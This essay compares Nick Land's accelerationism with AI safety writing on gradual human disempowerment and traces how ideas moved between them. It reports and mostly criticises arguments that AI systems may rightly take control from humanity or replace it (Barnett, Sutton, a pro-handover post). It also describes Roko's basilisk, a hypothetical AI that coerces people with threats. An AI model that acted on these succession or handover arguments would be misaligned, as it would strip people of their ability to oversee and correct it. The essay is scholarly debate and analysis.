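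Altman stated the opposite value when he announced OpenAI's proposal, writing that he loves technological acceleration, "but I love people more". He and Land could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to slow down.

Lotz mentions an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems safely, without fighting to keep control. Amodei has disputed the reporting and rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Unlike Land's view, the one Axios described includes the claim that people will be safe. Supporting that claim requires evidence that machines would look after people who no longer had any power over them. Mowshowitz accepts that a planned handover might turn out well, but thinks this would be very hard to achieve and that losing control by accident would be worse.

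*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "inevitable" but describes the belief in inevitable doom as false and self-fulfilling. These claims are consistent, since people can be sure that a technology is coming without knowing who will control it. Belief in inevitability can work as a hyperstition, an idea that helps make itself true. If officials assume that no limit on AI will hold, they won't pay for inspectors, and the limit will fail.

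### What would count against inevitability

Land's 2017 essay gives no date by which the process must escape, so he can treat any successful restraint as a postponement. A fair test must set in advance how long the restraint has to last. Five years would be a reasonable minimum, because it is several times the lead American companies have over Chinese ones. The restraint would also have to require sacrifice, bind both the United States and China, and allow outsiders to check for cheating. If inspectors found few violations and the companies that obeyed kept their customers, Land's claim about evasion would be very hard to defend.

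That would still leave gradual disempowerment possible, because it depends on how people use AI. A country might provide evidence against it by keeping human officials and judges in charge of important decisions for a decade after machines could do the work more cheaply, without falling far behind its neighbours.

The process could also end without anyone steering it. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, Tuomas's article on Land, sets the threat of climate crisis against Land's vision of a technological singularity. A war over Taiwan could also cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. Either event might prove Land's forecast wrong without showing that people can control where capital goes.

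Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January, so a smaller piece of evidence should arrive soon. If rivals have used the six weeks to overtake Anthropic and it resumes training before it is ready, that will support Land. If Anthropic extended the delay and its rivals did the same, that would count against him.

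## One mechanism and two opposite verdicts

Land hopes that nobody stops capital from escaping human control, while Kulveit and colleagues hope that somebody does. They may disagree because they are describing different processes or because they want different things. The table compares their accounts with those in the slow-AI essays.

| | Land | Slow-AI essays | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
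| What drives the process | Positive feedback between commerce and machinery | Each company's need for revenue, under pressure from investors and rivals | Competition between firms, between states and between ideas |
| What counts as the agent | Technocapital as a whole | The corporation, or for Leggett the whole corporate market | No single agent |
| Role of human labour | A temporary part that machines will replace | The working parts of a corporation, each of them replaceable | A main reason why institutions serve people |
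| Role of the state | A brake that keeps getting weaker | The main protection, though companies can capture it | Serves people while it needs them, and less once it doesn't |
| Endpoint | Intelligence that no longer needs people | No fixed endpoint, but continuing harm | People permanently without influence, and perhaps extinct |

The slow-AI essays fit least well. Stross and Chiang describe companies that pursue the wrong goals but still need staff at nearly every step. Such companies could harm people for centuries without replacing them.

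Land and Kulveit and colleagues also both think that competition rewards whoever replaces people with machines, that the gains pay for more machines, and that people lose control as they become less necessary. For example, a haulage company that replaces its dispatchers with software can charge less, win customers from its rivals and spend the profit on self-driving lorries. Once the drivers have gone, nobody at the company can go on strike. Land would say that capital had got rid of something that slowed it down, while Kulveit and colleagues would say that the company had lost a reason to treat its drivers well. Both descriptions are correct, because the threat of a strike can slow a company down and also protect its workers.

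Their forecasts differ about what happens next. Land thinks the process has a purpose, which is to increase intelligence. Kulveit and colleagues don't need it to have one. They predict only that a machine economy might end up serving unspecified "human-irrelevant goals". If machines replaced everyone and then kept trading with one another without becoming more intelligent, Kulveit and colleagues would still have been right about the loss of human influence, but Land's forecast of rising intelligence would have been wrong.

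They also disagree about how human needs have affected growth so far. Land sees these needs as slowing growth, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output. Most firms would have little to do without human customers. A clerk who goes home at six slows production a little, but she then has time to spend her wages on things that other firms make. Land's view would be accurate only after machines had also replaced people as customers, as they do in Critch and Russell's production web.

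These are real differences, but they don't explain the opposite verdicts. Land could accept everything in the 2025 paper and still welcome the result.

### Four standards for one imagined future

Suppose that by 2150 machines produce 1,000 times as much as the world economy does today. The machines run the companies, and governments follow their advice. Eight billion people share 1% of the output, so they are on average about ten times as rich as people are now. Nobody mistreats them, but their decisions don't matter outside their own homes.

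Whether this future is good depends on the standard a person applies. It may also depend on whether the machines are conscious and whether people still exist.

| Standard | Conscious machines, comfortable people | Unconscious machines, comfortable people | Conscious machines, no people | Unconscious machines, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What humans want | mixed | mixed | bad | bad |
| Welfare of all sentient beings | very good, if the machines live well | good | good, if the machines live well | nearly worthless |
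| Amount of intelligence | very good | very good | very good | very good |
| Human self-government | bad | bad | bad | bad |

Kulveit and colleagues mainly use the first standard. In a footnote, they define "alignment" as how far a system gives people what they want, and say they aren't judging whether it is ethical or just. By this standard the comfortable versions are mixed, because most people want some influence as well as comfort. Hong Kong under British rule is a mild example. By 1993 its average income was higher than Britain's, but no governor had ever been elected. When Britain first let residents directly elect some of their legislators, in 1991, voters gave nearly all of those seats to candidates who wanted more democracy.

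Kulveit and colleagues note, however, that culture shapes what people want. If machines taught the children and wrote the films, people in 2150 might be content without influence. Anyone who still objected to this would have to give weight to what people want today, or hold that self-government matters even for people who no longer want it.

Kulveit and colleagues come close to the second position. They say it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct resources towards ends of their own choosing, even if their quality of life stayed the same. So they also rely on the standard of self-government, which they need to condemn a future in which everyone is rich.

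In his later writing, Land judges futures by how much intelligence they contain, because he thinks intelligence must serve itself. By that standard, all four futures are equally good, and so is a fifth in which the machines are just as intelligent but in constant pain. Most people would see this as a reason to reject the standard, though Land might see it as a sign that they are still putting feelings first.

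### Barnett's case for peaceful disempowerment

Matthew Barnett, who in 2025 co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, thinks a future like this could be good. In an April 2024 comment on the paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he complained that "disempowerment" could mean a world where people receive less than 1% of income but live well, or one where they are poor and oppressed. He found the first acceptable and roughly what he expected, and the second much worse but less likely.

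In January 2025 he put a fuller argument to Kulveit and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum. In paraphrase:

1. A group can lose relative power while its members become better off, because one side's gain needn't be the other's loss.
2. AIs may be moral patients, which are beings whose interests matter for their own sake.
3. From an impartial point of view, the line between biological and silicon minds is arbitrary.
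4. So if AIs gain power peacefully and lawfully, the result could be good even though people lose influence.

Barnett compares people to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class, but many lived well and some became industrialists. Most other people eventually gained, and hardly anyone now wishes the aristocrats had stopped industrialization.

Duvenaud uses the same history as a warning, as does Beren (2024) in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Neither they nor Barnett disputes that the aristocrats lost ground. Barnett asks whether society as a whole was better off, while Duvenaud and Beren ask what happened to the aristocrats, whose position humans would now occupy.

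Even for that group, the answer varied. Under a 1903 Act, the British government helped Irish tenants buy their farms and paid the landlords a bonus for selling. In 1917 the Bolsheviks took Russian landlords' estates and paid them nothing. The Irish landlords still had seats and allies in Parliament, while the Russian landlords no longer had any power to object. This is awkward for Barnett, because it suggests that a declining group does well partly by keeping some influence.

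### Trade, law and land

Ian Turner, another forum user, asked what people could offer in trade if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, and could live off these as retired people do. Turner then asked whether AIs would invest better than people and end up owning everything.

A calculation shows how both could be right. Say people start with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%. After living costs, people's wealth grows by 2% a year and the AIs' by 10%. After a century people are seven times richer, as Barnett would expect, but own only about 5% of all wealth. They could easily afford mass-produced goods. But if the price of land rose in line with total wealth, their money would buy only a twentieth as much land as at the start.

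Turner had also asked what "peacefully and lawfully" could mean once people had lost their power over the law and the use of force. Barnett replied that the rest of society could already kill any one of us and take our belongings, but the law protects us anyway. Turner still doubted that human laws would bind superintelligent machines, and asked whether chimpanzees could have kept people out of their forests by passing a law.

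The law protects individuals partly because nearly everyone else needs the same protection. AIs might need property law too, but they could apply it only among themselves. In the nineteenth century, for example, American courts enforced contracts between citizens while the government broke many of its treaties with Native American nations. Barnett agrees that it would be bad if AIs left many people destitute, and he thinks there will be so much wealth that providing for everybody will be easy. That may be true, but the owners of the wealth would also have to want to provide for everybody.

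The impartial half of his argument has a different weakness. The Industrial Revolution was good because the people who gained had lives that could go better or worse, and we don't know whether machines do. It would not have been good if the aristocrats had lost out to steam engines alone. Barnett describes his view as a form of preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how far they satisfy preferences. If preferences count even when nobody feels anything, a paperclip maximiser's preference for paperclips counts too. Barnett suggests drawing the line at sentience rather than biology. That would exclude an unconscious paperclip maximiser, but it makes his argument depend on whether machines can feel.

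### A Disneyland with no children

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a society full of economic and technical marvels with nobody there to benefit from them, which he called a Disneyland with no children. This society corresponds to the last column of the table, where the machines are unconscious and the people are gone.

Bostrom reached this picture by thinking about competition. Human minds copied into computers might find that specialised programs could do part of their thinking more cheaply. They would hand over one mental function after another until nothing conscious remained. Bostrom's argument resembles those of Land and of Kulveit and colleagues, except that the replacement happens inside a mind rather than a company. His argument gives no reason to expect a competitive economy to keep consciousness unless it is useful for the work.

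*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found two speakers who reasoned that value may depend on consciousness, in which case ending all consciousness would destroy everything of value. Some philosophers have defended the opposite view. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either, though he had changed his mind by 1912. Land needs something like Moore's earlier view to hold for intelligence, so that it would have value even if nothing were conscious.

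It will be hard to tell which column of the table we are heading for. A model trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, so we can't find out by asking it. This gives an impartial person a strong reason to wait. If a machine civilisation could last a million years, delaying it by a century to study consciousness would lose 0.01% of that time, while filling the whole period with machines that feel nothing might waste all of it.

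Barnett opposes delay because he thinks faster AI development could bring medical advances that save billions of lives. About 60 million people die every year, so the point is serious. But it is a reason to build AI that helps doctors, which doesn't require giving AI control of the economy or the state.

### Adding up happiness

If the machines are conscious, impartial reasoning can lead further than Barnett goes. Suppose the resources that support one person could run 1,000 digital minds, each with a hundredth of a person's happiness. Together they would have ten times the person's happiness, so someone who wanted only to maximise total happiness would replace every person with digital minds.

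*Eigenism* (2026) treats this as a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the result that an enormous population of barely happy people would be better than a smaller, very happy one. It replies that wellbeing counts morally when it is connected to a community, and that individuals matter most when they bring something irreplaceable, so another copy of an existing mind would add very little.

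One objection to the reply is that identical twins with toothache have two toothaches, however alike they are. The reply also applies only if people are replaced by copies. A varied society of machines that cared about one another could still outweigh us by this measure.

Barnett avoids the extreme conclusion by insisting that the change be peaceful and lawful. But maximizing total happiness doesn't require that, since a violent takeover could lead to a larger total. The condition needs another basis, such as a belief that individuals have rights. Anyone who accepts a right not to be killed can then ask whether people also have a right to a say in how they live.

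### People who want machines to succeed us

Some people go beyond accepting a smaller role for humans and think machines may rightly take over from us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists" and argues for a new humanism to oppose them. The best known is Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in March 2025.

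Sutton compares AIs to children, as Moravec did in the title of his book *Mind Children* (1988). In a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

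Parents don't want such a button, but most would want the police to stop a grown-up child who was attacking the neighbours. The remark about DNA also misses what people object to. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, yet when one dies, the survival of the other doesn't make up for it. People fear that an extinction would take away one another and whatever they might have gone on to do.

Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on the same essay. Its headline overstates the article, which describes people who are "pretty okay" with being replaced rather than hoping for it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes successionists such as Daniel Faggella, who opposes human torment and destruction, from more extreme groups such as Way of the Future, a religion founded in 2015 to worship an AI god. The paper objects even to the moderate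 view because humanity would be giving up the power to set its own goals.

In 2017, Altman hoped that people would merge with machines instead of dying out. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the merger would also end the species, because he imagines people becoming digital minds. Whether that would be a tragedy depends on whether those people survive the change. If a woman whose mind runs on a computer is still the same person, who remembers her childhood and loves her children, the species could disappear without anyone dying. But if the program only resembles her, she has died, even though it has her memories.

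Many successionists also assume that smarter minds will be morally better. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, accepts that this is conceivable if moral truths exist and reasoning can discover them. But philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist and what they would be, so we can't know what a machine that discovered them would believe, or whether we would like what it did.

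Giving AI more control could also lead people to believe in succession. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which people gain wealth and status by giving AI more control, and come to believe in AI rights and succession because these ideas justify what they are already doing. A self-serving belief can still be true, but its popularity among people who profit from it would be poor evidence that it is.

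### Arguments from self-government

In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes almost the same mechanism as Kulveit and colleagues, which doesn't require any AI to rebel. Ball calls the widespread belief that this will end human primacy "the silent consensus", and he rejects that future even if the machines are kind.

He expects a critic to say that people don't control the world today. He agrees that nobody is in overall charge, but points out that no other species seriously competes with people for resources. That is a fair answer, since people can lose a collective position that no individual ever held.

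Ball defends human primacy by arguing that a citizen keeps her standing even if her neighbour has better judgment, so his case doesn't depend on people always understanding things better than machines. This is a good reason to let people keep a say, but it doesn't show that they should have the main say. The cleverer neighbour is a citizen too, and if machines had equal standing and greatly outnumbered us, they could outvote us.

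Ball's other reason is that people built civilisation and are responsible for looking after it. But an English duke in 1800 could have said something similar about his ancestors and his county. To reject the duke's claim but keep his own, Ball would need to show that machines differ from people in a way that farm labourers didn't differ from dukes. If machines can't feel anything, that would be such a difference.

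In a statement that Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* reprints, Amodei says that people shouldn't give up self-determination even if an autocrat would make faster or better decisions, and that the same argument applies "word for word" to rule by machines. He distinguishes such rule from letting AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear for a single job, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence through a very large number of such jobs, without anyone voting to be governed by AI.

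*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes the opposite view. It argues that if AI really shares our aims, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old.

We do overrule ten-year-olds, but we stop when they grow up, even if they remain foolish. An adult may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends. People can also govern themselves while letting experts decide many things. Many parliaments, for example, have given central banks control of interest rates, and can change the law if they regret it. The standard of self-government therefore allows people to hand decisions to AI as long as they can take them back, so the permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict would violate it.

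### Which premise changes the verdict

Someone who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues could move to Barnett's view by giving all sentient beings equal weight and no longer valuing self-government for its own sake. She would also have to believe that the machines will be conscious, that their lives will be good, and that people will keep enough property and legal protection to live well. Barnett could move the other way by doubting any of these claims, or by deciding that wealth can't replace people's right to a say.

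The view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* requires a smaller change. A person can favour handing over control while still judging the future by what happens to humans, if she thinks AI will reliably pursue human aims and that what people receive matters more than who decides.

Discoveries about machines alone would not bring her to Land's later view, because she would also have to accept that more intelligence is good even when nobody benefits from it. For the same reason, evidence about machines is unlikely to change Land's mind. Proof that machines feel nothing would remove the impartial case for letting them replace us, but by Land's standard their replacing us would be just as good as before.

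## What each side took from the other

Land and the writers who worry about AI have borrowed from each other since at least 2014, but similar forecasts don't prove borrowing. Land, the slow-AI essays and "Gradual Disempowerment" share some ideas because one writer names another as a source, some because both read the same older book, and some because they reached the same idea separately.

### Alexander on Moloch

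The best-documented way that Land's ideas reached AI risk is through Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who disputed Chiang's essay. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) asks why people keep up arrangements that nearly all of them dislike. His answer is competition, which he calls Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He imagines rats that reach an island full of food and spend their free time on art. When the island fills up, rats that give up art to look for food raise more young, and after some generations no rat makes art.

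One version of Alexander's essay lists Land's post "On Gnon" among that month's reading, next to Ginsberg's poem and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so Alexander is an explicit link between the two sides. "Gnon" is the initials of "Nature and Nature's God", reversed and with one letter changed. As Alexander reads him, Land thinks societies decline when they defy natural law, for example by supporting people who couldn't survive alone. But Land had also defined Gnon as "no less than reality", in a post that *rationalist gods*, a collection of quotations, dates to 2013. Charity is as real as competition, so that definition gives no reason to prefer either.

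Alexander wrote that Land had gone "99.9% of the path" to the right view of the future but missed the orthogonality thesis. He meant that Land was right about where competition leads but wrong to expect the outcome to be valuable. But Land had considered the thesis and rejected it.

The passage in Alexander closest to "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) describes a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that sells to Americans. It has to pay enough to attract workers and make coffee good enough to attract customers, so competition gives both groups some of what they want. If somebody invents a cheaper coffee-picking robot, the plantation no longer has to please the workers, and without wages they can't become anyone's customers either. Alexander thought capitalism might eventually shut out all of humanity this way, although a few robot owners might gain for a while. He made this argument, that capitalism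 serves people partly because it needs their labour, more than ten years before the paper did. The passage doesn't mention Land, but nearby Alexander credits Marx with understanding that competition can force an employer to be cruel even if he isn't greedy.

Alexander suggested that a monarch escapes these pressures because he has already won every competition. Several readers objected that a king depends on generals and officials and has to keep them loyal. Kulveit and colleagues later based their account of the state on this same dependence and on what happens when machines end it.

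Alexander hoped for a superintelligence that shares human values and tends the universe like a gardener. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has used Alexander's essay as an example of a wish, common among people who fear AI, to bring everything under control. Land had made a similar complaint about the human security system. Carlsmith's warning is easier to accept because he shares the fear of AI and objects to only one response to it.

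### The economy without people

Alexander returned to Land in *Book Review* (May 2016), a Slate Star Codex post on *The Age of Em* by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson's "ems" are human minds copied into computers. An employer who needs a thousand programmers can copy one excellent programmer a thousand times, so wages fall to the cost of running the computers. Alexander thought this resembled the future Land describes, but warned that he might have misunderstood Land.

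Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the workers with robots and the inventor and chief executive with software, because each change raises profits. Banks that seek only their own growth replace the shareholders. In the end, the customers are other companies, whose trucks carry raw materials. Once every company has done this, algorithms lend to algorithms, and factories make robots for mines that supply the factories. Alexander calls this economy "utterly pointless", even though it grows by the usual measures and might reach other planets.

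He noted that Land "doesn't see this as a dystopia" and accused him of confusing a maximally efficient economy with God.

Alexander wrote in his review that ems drugged to think only about work would hardly differ from machines. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander seemed to value people only for their leisure, which was odd in someone who worked so hard himself. This is a fair reply about ems who enjoy their work, but it doesn't apply to the battery company, because no one is left there to enjoy the work.

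Readers questioned the idea of an economy with no people in it, and Alexander answered them in *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex, which he described as "inspired by" Land. He repeated the battery story but left out the review's sentence saying that no humans remained. He also reduced the loop to two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. They could keep trading, and fill the universe with steel and robots, even if no one else wanted either.

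Removing people from an economy doesn't by itself make it self-sustaining. A loop like this also has to produce more than it uses up, a condition Alexander doesn't discuss. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 12 tonnes before it wears out. The stock of steel then grows by 20% each cycle and is about 9,100 times larger after 50 cycles. If the robot mines enough for only 9 tonnes, the loop shrinks by 10% each cycle and needs outside money to keep going.

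Alexander had his own doubts about a loop of steel and robots. He reasoned that the first companies sold things to people, later ones supplied those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately exist to meet some human demand. Nobody wants such a loop, so it could form only by accident. His example of an accident is a book about fly genetics that two sellers' pricing programs pushed above $20 million on Amazon. One program kept its price about 27% above the other's, while the other kept its price just below the first's. This positive feedback drove both prices up, but nobody bought the book at that price, and it fell to about $100 after people noticed.

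He thought a slow drift was also possible if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from any human customer and each layer slightly misread the one below it. If each layer passes on 99% of what the layer below wants, only 37% of what the customer wanted remains after a hundred layers, and at 95% less than 1% remains. This assumes nobody corrects the errors, but customers who get the wrong goods normally complain.

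Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would probably improve itself explosively while still in the laboratory, before anyone could build an economy around it.

### From the essay to the 2025 paper

Kulveit and colleagues cite "Ascended Economy?" for the narrower point that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Alexander's example was a ride-sharing service like Uber without a company. The software would take a small cut of each fare and use it to pay whoever supplied computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the service would have no office to close.

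Alexander also mentioned the DAO, an investment fund without managers that ran on the Ethereum network. In June 2016 someone used a flaw in its code to take about a third of its money. Most of the people running Ethereum then agreed to change the network's records to return the money. People could still overrule the software, even though nobody was officially in charge.

The 2025 paper also cites Leggett, who described the whole corporate market as a superintelligence. Its reference list includes neither Land nor Chiang. Land is therefore linked to the paper indirectly, through a cited essay that he inspired.

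This makes it likely that at least one of the paper's authors had seen Land's name attached to the idea of an economy without people, but it doesn't show that any of them had read him or taken their argument from him. The sentence that cites Alexander doesn't depend on Land, since the idea of self-owning software comes more from cryptocurrency than from "Meltdown". The argument about labour could have come from Alexander's coffee plantation example, which he didn't credit to Land. The missing citation doesn't prove that they were unaware of Land, either. Some readers knew where the parable came from, and one called it "Scott's dystopian rendering of Land's vision".

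Some of the similarity comes from shared sources. Kulveit and colleagues cite Hanson and Bostrom, who also influenced Alexander's essays, and Land spent years arguing with Bostrom's ideas.

### What Land took from AI safety

Land's borrowings are easier to trace because he named his opponents. He used Omohundro's list of instrumental drives as evidence that intelligence can have no other goals, and he built "Will-to-Think" on Yudkowsky's story about Gandhi and the pill. In his 2014 talk, he pointed to researchers who had moved from building AI to protecting people from it, whom he saw as recruits to the human security system. The shift he described fits Yudkowsky, who helped found an institute in 2000 to hasten superintelligence and then decided that making it safe came first.

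In 2015 he taught a course on AI risk at the New Centre for Research & Practice. According to a third party's summary in *Book Summaries*, the course covered what "Anthropol", a hypothetical global agency that protects humanity from machines, would have to watch for.

The course relied on the intelligence explosion, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965 and Yudkowsky later developed. When a machine can improve its own design, each improvement makes the next one easier. Land had described capitalism in the 1990s as a circuit that redesigns itself as it grows, and Good and Yudkowsky gave him a specific machine to which that description could apply.

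The notes also record Land's objection to using the paperclip maximiser as the model of an intelligence explosion. He found the choice strange because making paperclips doesn't make the machine more intelligent. But self-improvement can still be an instrumental goal for the maximiser, since a more intelligent machine could make more paperclips later.

Land preferred Roko's basilisk, which he reportedly called the most glorious monster in the Western tradition. According to Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017), a user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded. In the thought experiment, a future AI punishes people who knew that it might exist but didn't help to build it. The threat applies only to people who have heard of it, and it gives them a reason to help.

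Roko's basilisk suited Nick Land because he had written of an invasion from the future 17 years earlier, though there is no known link from that essay to Roko. The basilisk's threat, that a future AI will punish people who didn't help create it, is weak because punishing people once the AI exists can't make it exist any sooner. Defenders reply that the AI might still follow a policy of punishment because people could predict it and would help in order to avoid it. But people can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes those who did help, which leaves them with no reason to obey either.

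In the notes, Land also compared a society in which machines do all the work and everyone receives a basic income to a zoo, whose animals are healthy and cheerful but produce nothing. This resembles what Kulveit and colleagues later called relative disempowerment, though again there is no known link. Land allowed that people, unlike zoo animals, might govern themselves, which is an important exception because people who govern themselves can replace the keepers.

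He also suggested that Google and Facebook might already be primitive artificial intelligences, two years before Stross and Chiang made similar comparisons. He took the idea from Gibson's fiction, in which giant companies survive the killing of their executives.

### AI safety researchers who read Land

In *Book review* (2024), Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata, recommended *Xenosystems*, a collection of Land's blog posts, to LessWrong readers. She thought politics had become more important to AI alignment, partly because her former employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had turned to policy. She also thought answering Land was a way to answer the more intellectual parts of effective accelerationism.

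Taylor admires Land's realism, meaning his habit of studying a problem before proposing a solution, which makes his claims specific enough to be proved wrong. She accepts his case against the loose version of orthogonality. She also accepts enough of his political premises to count as a neoreactionary in his sense, though she has only ever voted Democrat. But she doubts the neoreactionary claim that politics always drifts left, citing Javier Milei's libertarian government in Argentina as a counterexample. She also thinks Yarvin's theory that universities and the press control opinion is out of date.

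Other people in AI safety have also found Land useful without having to share his hopes. They keep his account of time but replace the invasion from the future with agents who act on predictions.

### Stross, Chiang and *Accelerando*

The slow-AI essayists took more from AI safety than from Land. Stross used the paperclip maximiser to describe companies, and Chiang began with Musk's strawberry-picking machine. Both turned these examples against the technology industry. Neither credits Land with the comparison between companies and AI.

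Stross had also imagined an economy without people much earlier. His novel *Accelerando* (2005), assembled from stories that began appearing in 2001, follows three generations of a family as self-running companies and machine minds take over the solar system. Their "Economy 2.0" is too fast and complicated for ordinary people, who flee to its edges. Stross wrote on his blog in 2013 that competition in the book goes so far that humans can't keep up, and that readers who thought the novel was optimistic had missed this.

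The title of Stross's *Accelerando* is a musical term for getting faster, and his known sources don't include accelerationism. He worked for an internet payments company during the dotcom boom. He has also described reading the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s forum for people who hoped technology would let them outgrow human limits. Hanson and Yudkowsky posted there, so Stross and the AI safety writers share an early influence.

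*Accelerando* also makes it harder to trace ideas in the 2025 paper back to Land. In his review of Hanson, Alexander mentions the novel before he mentions Land, and says that the minds running Economy 2.0 had stayed with him for years. His picture of an economy that leaves people behind therefore had at least two sources, Land and a novel that was already a warning.

### What didn't survive the borrowing

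Alexander retold Land's forecast but left out Land's approval of the outcome, and none of the later writers who passed the idea on to the 2025 paper restored it. Land had borrowed selectively too, taking Omohundro's account of AI drives without his alarm about them.

Sadie Plant's part of the Warwick work was lost more completely, and none of Alexander's three essays mentions her. "Meditations on Moloch" describes a hypothetical society that confines women to bearing children and outcompetes its neighbours. Alexander sides with the women who want to do something else, and treats competition as the threat to them. Plant had expected women to gain as machines escaped men's control. Her prediction was doubtful, but she reached it by asking which people the existing arrangements served.

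"Gradual Disempowerment" is mostly about what will happen to humans as a group, and Plant's question would improve its account of labour. English cotton mills needed women workers throughout the early nineteenth century and paid them, but a married woman's wages legally belonged to her husband until Parliament changed the law in 1870.
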